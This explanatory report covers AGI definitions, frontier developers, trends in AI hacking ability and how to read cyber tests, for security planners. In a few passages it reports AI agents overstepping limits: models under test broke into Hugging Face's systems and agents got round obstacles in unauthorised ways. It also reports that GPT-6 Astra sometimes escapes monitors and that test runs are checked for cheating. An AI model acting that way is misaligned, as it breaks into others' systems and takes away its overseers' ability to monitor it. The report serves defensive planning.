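# Artificial general intelligence programmes and the security of computer systems

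## The programmes and what they mean for computer security

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The exact threshold is not settled, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, points out that several companies have said they intend to build AGI. These companies train large general-purpose models and connect them to tools. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser.

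People who plan computer security cannot ignore the AGI programmes, because the models are already useful to attackers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a system that, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing the steps. This claim about one skill matters to a hospital or a bank whether or not Astra counts as an AGI, because their security plans rest on guesses about how many people can find a new flaw in the software they run and how long those people need. The AGI programmes are changing both numbers on a schedule that these organisations do not control and mostly cannot see.

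### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies, to describe systems that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). More definitions have appeared since then, and three come up most often.

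In its 2018 charter, OpenAI reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The yardstick is labour.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The two highest levels are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". A system's level depends on what it can do, so a system that is never deployed could still be a Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues think that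 Competent AGI best fits most older ideas of the term, and they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

The third definition comes from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It takes ten broad abilities from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. A total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them.

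GPT-6 Astra shows how much depends on the definition of AGI. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra meets the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggers anything in a contract (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The contract was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which, according to a report relayed earlier by the news site The Decoder, tied AGI to about $100 billion in returns for early investors.

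Astra is probably not an AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. Analysts at the market research firm Forrester observe in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra learns within a session but loses what it learned when the run ends. If that earns a zero for long-term memory storage, Astra cannot score above 90%, however well it does elsewhere.

DeepMind's ladder does not settle whether Astra is an AGI. The 2025 revision of the paper still listed Competent AGI as not yet achieved, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*, but that revision came out a year before Astra. Morris and colleagues also say that an unambiguous rating would need a standard set of tasks, which did not exist when they wrote. Forrester applied its own August 2025 definition and concluded that AGI is here. Depending on the assessment, the same model was an AGI, probably not an AGI, or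 unrated in the same month.

These verdicts depend on two less obvious choices: the comparison group and whether a system must act on its own. Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, whereas Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a much lower bar for a specialised job, and Todd's objection that employers do not hire randomly selected people to do most jobs applies here. On the second choice, *A Definition of AGI* does not state whether good answers to well-chosen prompts suffice, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. The difference is large in security, because a model that helps an expert who prompts it well makes that expert faster, while a model that needs no expert adds to the number of attackers.

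Any plan that uses the phrase "before AGI" or "after AGI", and any forecast of when AGI will arrive, therefore needs to specify a definition of AGI. For most security decisions, it seems better to leave the term out and name the ability that would change the decision.

### Who is building it

The table lists the main programmes as of December 2026. Its last column covers model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

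| Developer | Stated aim | Leading public model or family | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed for its flagships; open for the smaller gpt-oss models of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Transformative AI that helps people and society | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | AGI, developed responsibly | Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed for Gemini; open for the smaller Gemma models |
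| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Muse Spark, version 1.3 in September | Open for the older Llama models |
| xAI | To understand the universe | Grok | Open for some superseded Grok models |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | Its own MAI models, alongside OpenAI's | Open for the small Phi models |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba (China) | AGI | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen | Open for many of their leading models |

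The flagship models at the top of the table are all a few weeks old. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers the next day (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and OpenAI followed on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Access is cheap, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both costing $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $40 per million it returns. In September, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50.

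Whether a model's weights are open or closed matters a good deal for security. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it and cut some of them off. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away. Most of the leading open models come from Chinese developers, who also measure hacking ability. Z.ai has published results for its model GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by a technology consultancy, warns that Z.ai and OpenAI ran the test under different rules, so their scores are not comparable.

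The public can often buy only a restricted version of a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and any customer can use it. Organisations that want Mythos, which lacks those safeguards, must apply to Anthropic and pass a check. OpenAI makes a similar distinction within a single product. At launch, the public GPT-6 Astra refused the more advanced security tasks, including writing a demonstration attack for a known flaw, but would still review and repair code. OpenAI planned to give vetted organisations a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak. Google tested Carbon with the US government and a group of trusted defenders before the general launch, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026).

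Less is known about stronger models that no customer can use. Developers do not publish an inventory, so outsiders mostly learn of such a model when it is released or when something goes wrong. Some dates show the minimum time that these models existed before release. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) described Carbon as Google's strongest model on 28 October, thirteen days before the public could use it. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI was holding Astra back because of its hacking ability, four weeks before the model's release. In July, models that OpenAI was still testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It would be prudent to assume that the world's strongest model at any moment is not in the table and is at least weeks ahead of the public ones.

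Governments have little formal control over the release of frontier models. The United States reviews these models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and the review does not amount to permission. Europe has no check before release, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. The US government has more power informally. Earlier versions of Fable and Mythos went off the market after government directives, as Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. An organisation that builds its defence around one frontier model therefore has to plan for losing it at short notice.

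### From a flaw to an installed fix

In a hypothetical example, a chain of dental clinics uses a program from a small software company to let patients submit forms online. Because of a mistake in the program, it accepts a request from someone who has not signed in when one unusual situation occurs. A mistake in software or its configuration is called a vulnerability if it lets people do things they should not be able to do.

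On day 1 an attacker notices the vulnerability. The software company doesn't know about it, so no fix exists, which makes it a zero-day. The attacker spends a week developing an exploit, a method of using the vulnerability that works reliably against the clinics' server. On day 8 the attacker uses the exploit and can now run commands on one machine inside the clinics' network, a position called a foothold. The machine holds little of value, but an administrator once signed in there and left a password behind. Passwords, access keys and anything else that proves identity to a computer are called credentials. The attacker uses this one to sign in to the server that holds the patient records, which requires no further vulnerability because the attacker is signing in as the administrator.

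On day 20 another customer of the software company sees something odd and reports it. The company publishes a fix, or patch, on day 27. The clinics install it on day 55, once their supplier has a free weekend. The four weeks between the patch's publication and its installation on the machines that need it are called the patch gap. The gap creates its own danger, because every other attacker can learn from the published patch that the flaw exists and roughly where it is. People who would never have found the vulnerability themselves can attack the clinics between day 27 and day 55.

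Installing the patch closes the way in, but it does not remove the first attacker, who has been inside since day 8 and holds a valid password. The clinics still have to search their network for footholds and change their credentials. Some organisations plan for this by starting their exercises from the premise that an attacker is already inside, an approach called assumed compromise.

A capable model could shorten almost every stage of this story, for either side. The attacker might finish the exploit in hours instead of a week. But the software company could also have used a model to find and remove the mistake before selling the program, and the clinics' supplier could have used one to test the patch without waiting for a free weekend.

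### Why hacking ability does not wait for AGI

The attacker in this story needed to be able to read and write code, to be persistent, and to know something about how office networks work. All the definitions of AGI above require breadth, but nearly all of that breadth is irrelevant to this attack. A model that cannot follow a film or remember last month's conversation may still be able to find the mistake in the clinics' program.

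In the tables that OpenAI published at the launch, as noze reads them, Astra came fourth on a composite index of general ability, with 61.2 points against 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and Fable 5.1 solved 12.5%. A planner who followed only the general index would have missed Astra's large lead in a skill that matters to attackers.

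In the scheme proposed by Morris and colleagues, a system can be at a low level overall and still perform at a much higher level on some tasks. They warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may itself be a safety problem, for example if it learns chemical engineering before sound ethical reasoning. Hacking seems likely to be one of the early skills. Software is text, which language models handle well, and a computer can check at once whether an exploit works, so a developer can let a model practise on a huge number of problems without a person marking the results. Models' weak long-term memory is less of a handicap than it sounds, because many hacking tasks finish within one session and an agent can keep notes in a file.

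A model that can find new vulnerabilities would help a criminal group even if it is poor at the other parts of a break-in, such as choosing the victim, staying unnoticed and turning the access into money or influence. Criminal groups already have people for those tasks, but they tend to lack specialists who can find new vulnerabilities.

### Three routes to harm

The programmes can affect other people's computers when outsiders misuse the models, when the models act beyond their instructions, and when the models' discoveries weaken protections that everyone relies on. A measure that reduces one of these risks may not reduce the others.

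Misuse is the most familiar risk. Someone who wants to break into a network can get help from a capable model by using prompts that get past a public model's safeguards, downloading an open-weight model, or stealing the weights of a closed one. It is hard to tell from published scores how much safeguards reduce this risk. OpenAI ran Astra's exploit tests with the public product's safeguards switched off, which is the right way to find out what the model can do, but the results are a poor guide to what a subscriber will get from it. Safeguards also hinder defenders, because looking for a flaw to fix looks much like looking for one to exploit. OpenAI tightened them again for GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing may suffer, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

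An agent can exceed its instructions without any malicious person being involved. It meets an obstacle during a task and gets round it in a way that nobody authorised, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and insist that evaluators measure both. High hacking ability makes bad tendencies more dangerous, since an agent that can defeat a barrier may treat getting past it as part of the task. OpenAI reports progress on these tendencies. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, and can sometimes escape the company's monitors when testers tell it to try. This weakens the first finding, because a low count of flags is less reassuring when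 the monitoring is less reliable. The risk arises in the planner's own organisation as well as the developers', since any firm that gives an agent access to its network has put a capable actor behind its own defences.

Discovery differs from both in that it may involve no break-in by any model. Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If a model finds a much faster method for one of those problems, every product that relies on that problem becomes weaker at once, even if its code has no mistakes. The models can already do advanced mathematics. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, and Anthropic states that its newest models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Neither piece of work threatens encryption, but both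 belong to number theory, the branch of mathematics behind much of today's encryption.

The clinics could fix their vulnerability with a patch from one small company, but a weakened encryption method has no single owner who could issue a fix. The computers at both ends of a connection must adopt a new method before either can drop the old one. Even a prompt replacement protects only what people send afterwards, so an eavesdropper who recorded encrypted traffic years earlier and kept it could use the weakness to read it.

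## Estimating how fast AI capability will grow

A hospital's plan to replace its record system or retrain its security staff may run for three years, and developers will release many new models in that time. The planner therefore has to estimate what models will be able to do when the plan takes effect. The estimate can draw on measured trends, which show how quickly successive models have improved on one kind of task, and on expert forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone. Anyone can check a trend against the test results and update it when a new model comes out, but growth may not continue at the same rate. Forecasters can allow for chip supplies, money and law, which no test of a model measures. However, their milestones are mostly about replacing workers, while a security team needs to know how well AI can hack.

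### Measuring a time horizon

The trends below all use the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

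1. METR assembles self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. It gives the model a set of tools and runs it six times on every task, about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
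4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where T is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls off. When T equals H, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives T = H / 4^(1/b), so if b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

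An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people in the comparison are as unfamiliar with each task as a new hire would be, and someone who already knew the system would need less time. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

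The choice between the 50% and 80% success levels depends on how much harm a failure does. An attacker who can move on to another target can use a model that fails half the time, but a company that lets an agent change its firewall settings needs a more reliable one. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice affects a forecast's starting level much more than its growth rate.

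### Doubling times of 8, 4.7 and 3.6 months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies METR's method to hacking tasks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter.

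By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The new figure is for 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) first appeared, whereas the earlier chart went back to 2023. Part of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 therefore probably comes from leaving out the slower early years. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

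METR's estimates of the doubling time for software tasks have also shortened. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but AISI used METR's data to calculate 4.2 months for the period since late 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) put it at 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

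It seems reasonable to use METR's newer figure of 3.6 months in a security plan until a newer cyber figure is available, even though it doesn't measure hacking directly. AISI and METR got similar answers for the period they both covered, and software skill is a large part of hacking skill.

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months. With d = 8, a year contains one and a half doublings, and 2^1.5 is about 2.8. The other two doubling times give much larger numbers.

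| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | Time to grow twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 35 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 20 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 16 months |

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the best model has an 80% horizon of eight hours on the tasks that worry a company. The company wants to divide its network into separately guarded parts before models reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon would reach that level, a twentyfold increase, in October 2029 if it doubles every eight months, in August 2028 if it doubles every 4.7 months, and in March 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months. A company that budgeted on the eight-month figure could have an undivided network for 19 months after models reached 160 hours.

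Recent experience suggests that this kind of mistake is easy to make. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on its cyber tasks. From that starting point, the formula gives a horizon of 45 minutes after a year at the slowest rate and 161 minutes at the fastest. METR had tested Mythos Preview by 8 May 2026, little more than seven months later, and AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at these tasks when it came out, which would make the starting point too low, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

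### Where extrapolation goes wrong

The doubling time is more robust than the horizon itself. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by LessWrong forum member ErnestScribbler (2026), carried that uncertainty through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

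A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size in today's horizon moves a projected date by a little over four months at the fastest rate and by almost ten months at the slowest. Choosing the wrong doubling time moved the date by 19 months in the example of the company's network, so a planner with limited time should spend it on estimating the doubling time.

Long tasks are scarce because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. When METR enlarged its test in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. AISI's longest cyber task takes 12 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate the point on the curve where its success rate drops, so the error bars become very wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was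 about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding new, longer tasks solves this problem but can change the measured trend, which METR has found depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

Token limits bias the cyber series downwards. AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models. Without the limit, its success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would still help. A well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million. Recent models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the limit probably makes the series understate the growth in capability as well as its level.

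A single jump in capability is hard to interpret when it happens. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the guess much too conservative. But METR's figure for the best horizon in November was at most 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose, but Cotra's original guess looks much better now than it did in March, and a planner who had rewritten everything because of Opus 4.6 would have overreacted.

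Doublings may also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks is within this 2-to-30-minute range. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, some of the recent rise in AISI's series took relatively little progress, and later doublings will take more.

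The largest disagreement is over what horizons mean outside a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks from their own staff. For 1 September 2026, Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from a general index of model ability. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure, and real assignments may include some that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth are like that, no model can reach 80% overall. Even so, METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

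For hacking, the size of this discount probably varies with the stage of the attack. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no speed-up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Exploits are as easy to check as programs, but the other stages of an attack are harder to check. The benchmark trend therefore probably predicts progress in finding and exploiting flaws better than progress in running a whole campaign.

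### AI that speeds up AI research

All the calculations so far hold the doubling time fixed. It could shrink if AI takes over the work of improving AI. A fall from 3.6 to 1.8 months would raise a year's growth from tenfold to about a hundredfold.

The most important evidence that AI progress is accelerating comes from one company, Anthropic. METR spent several months examining its internal data and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.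 Public models alone provide weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that they are consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Capability depends on both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra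 raises the estimate to around ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The similarity is suggestive, but such self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

OpenAI has published more data, with mixed results. In September, it said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its counts of code written and experiments run, because research has other bottlenecks. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of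 training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

Agents are weakest where research needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at test design, however. Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

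Even full automation of AI research would not necessarily lead to runaway growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for runaway growth afterwards. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled without being stopped by a shortage of computing power for experiments. This is evidence against the view that such a shortage would limit progress immediately, though it could still do so later. On the public evidence, I think some acceleration is likely but its size is very uncertain, so a halved doubling time belongs in a security plan as a stress case rather than the central estimate.

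### Two forecasts with different questions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in response to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

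They used half a dozen methods, and most of the resulting dates lie between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate for Anthropic or the company's own figures, and an error in those would affect every method that uses them.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and other experts, along with "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. These forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert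 considered 80% likely.

The panel's question had much stricter conditions. The AI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the panel has to agree that this has happened. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company for years without meeting these conditions. The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment came out.

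The difference in questions cannot explain the whole gap, because the panel was also cautious about time horizons. The median expert expected models to succeed at 80% of software tasks of eight hours or more by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey started, and it would reach eight hours in late 2027 even if it doubled only every eight months. The experts also expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

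The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. But in August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report.

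For a security planner, the forecasts are most useful as a warning of how much forecasters disagree. Neither milestone is a hacking ability, and models may become skilled enough at hacking to threaten a particular network long before either date. Time horizons are also hard to convert into milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they do not know which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

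### Planning with a range of dates

A planner can avoid choosing between these views by working with several dates and deciding in advance what would change them. The company that wants to divide its network already has three dates, from March 2028 to October 2029. Allowing for a 2.3-fold error in today's horizon widens the range to between November 2027 and August 2030. Cheap measures that would be worthwhile anyway can be planned around the earliest date. Expensive ones can wait for a trigger, meaning a published result that starts the work, but only if that leaves enough time to finish.

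The growth formula shows where to set the trigger. If a measure takes L months to put in place and the horizon doubles every d months, the work has to start when the horizon reaches the dangerous level divided by 2^(L/d). Suppose dividing the network takes twelve months and the dangerous level is 160 hours. With a doubling time of eight months, the trigger is 57 hours. With the fastest doubling time, 3.6 months, it is 16 hours, only one doubling above the company's starting point of eight. At that rate, a trigger at 80 hours would give less than four months' warning for work that takes twelve.

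Other events should prompt a review of the dates themselves:

| Event | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| AISI or METR publishes a new doubling time | Recalculate all the dates |
| A model solves nearly all the longest tasks in a test | Treat its horizon as a minimum, and find a harder test |
| One model lands far above the trend | Bring cheap measures forward, and wait for the next models before moving the central date |
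| A developer reports that AI has taken over most of its research | Give the case with a halved doubling time more weight |
| Two estimates in a row show slower growth | Consider delaying the most expensive measures |

The plan also needs a review at fixed intervals, whether or not any of these events has occurred. The AI Futures Project aims to revise its forecasts every quarter, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Published measurements can arrive late or not at all. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, skips some releases, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

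## Reading a test of hacking ability

Several of the events that should change a security plan are published test results, so a planner has to know what a result measures before acting on it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The better model's median cost was $168. The details of the test don't justify treating that figure as the price of breaking into any company, or dismissing the result because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

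### Puzzles, exploits and whole networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. Puzzles take few resources to run and a program can mark them, so testers can run many attempts and track progress over years. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

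A model that attempts a puzzle can take it for granted that a weakness exists. It also needs only a few skills at a time, whereas an attack on a company takes dozens of steps in a row, and small failure rates add up. If an attack has n steps and the model completes each one with probability s, independently of the others, its chance of completing the attack is

P = s^n

If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 96% per step it finishes 27% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. This calculation is crude, because a real agent can retry a step or find a way around it. But it helps explain why models did well on puzzles long before they could finish a whole attack, and why a small improvement in reliability can produce a large jump in completed attacks.

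In an exploit-development benchmark, the model receives a known flaw in real software and has to produce a working exploit. Attackers are in the same position during the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation. A high score suggests that this gap is becoming more dangerous. The score does not show whether the model could have found the flaw itself, reached the vulnerable machine, or done anything useful once inside.

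Some testers instead give the model a goal on current, unmodified software and let it look for its own way in. A success may involve a zero-day, so these tests provide evidence about attacks that no existing patch can stop. Failures are harder to interpret, because the software may contain no exploitable flaw.

Cyber ranges come closest to a real break-in because the model has to plan, combine many steps and recover when one fails. A range can take months to build and each run can take many hours, so testers have few ranges and make few runs on each. Results from ranges therefore tend to have the widest margins of error.

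Puzzle scores can also be less precise than they look. In a later AISI comparison that gentic.news reported, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was 73%. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 points, perhaps because AISI had changed the set of puzzles. That is more than the 2.8-point gap between the two models, so it would be unwise to rank them on this evidence.

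### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Step counts are useful because they show partial progress. A planner who tracked only full completions would have seen none until April, although Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

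"Cooling Tower" simulates an organisation with industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April. AISI warned against being reassured by this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

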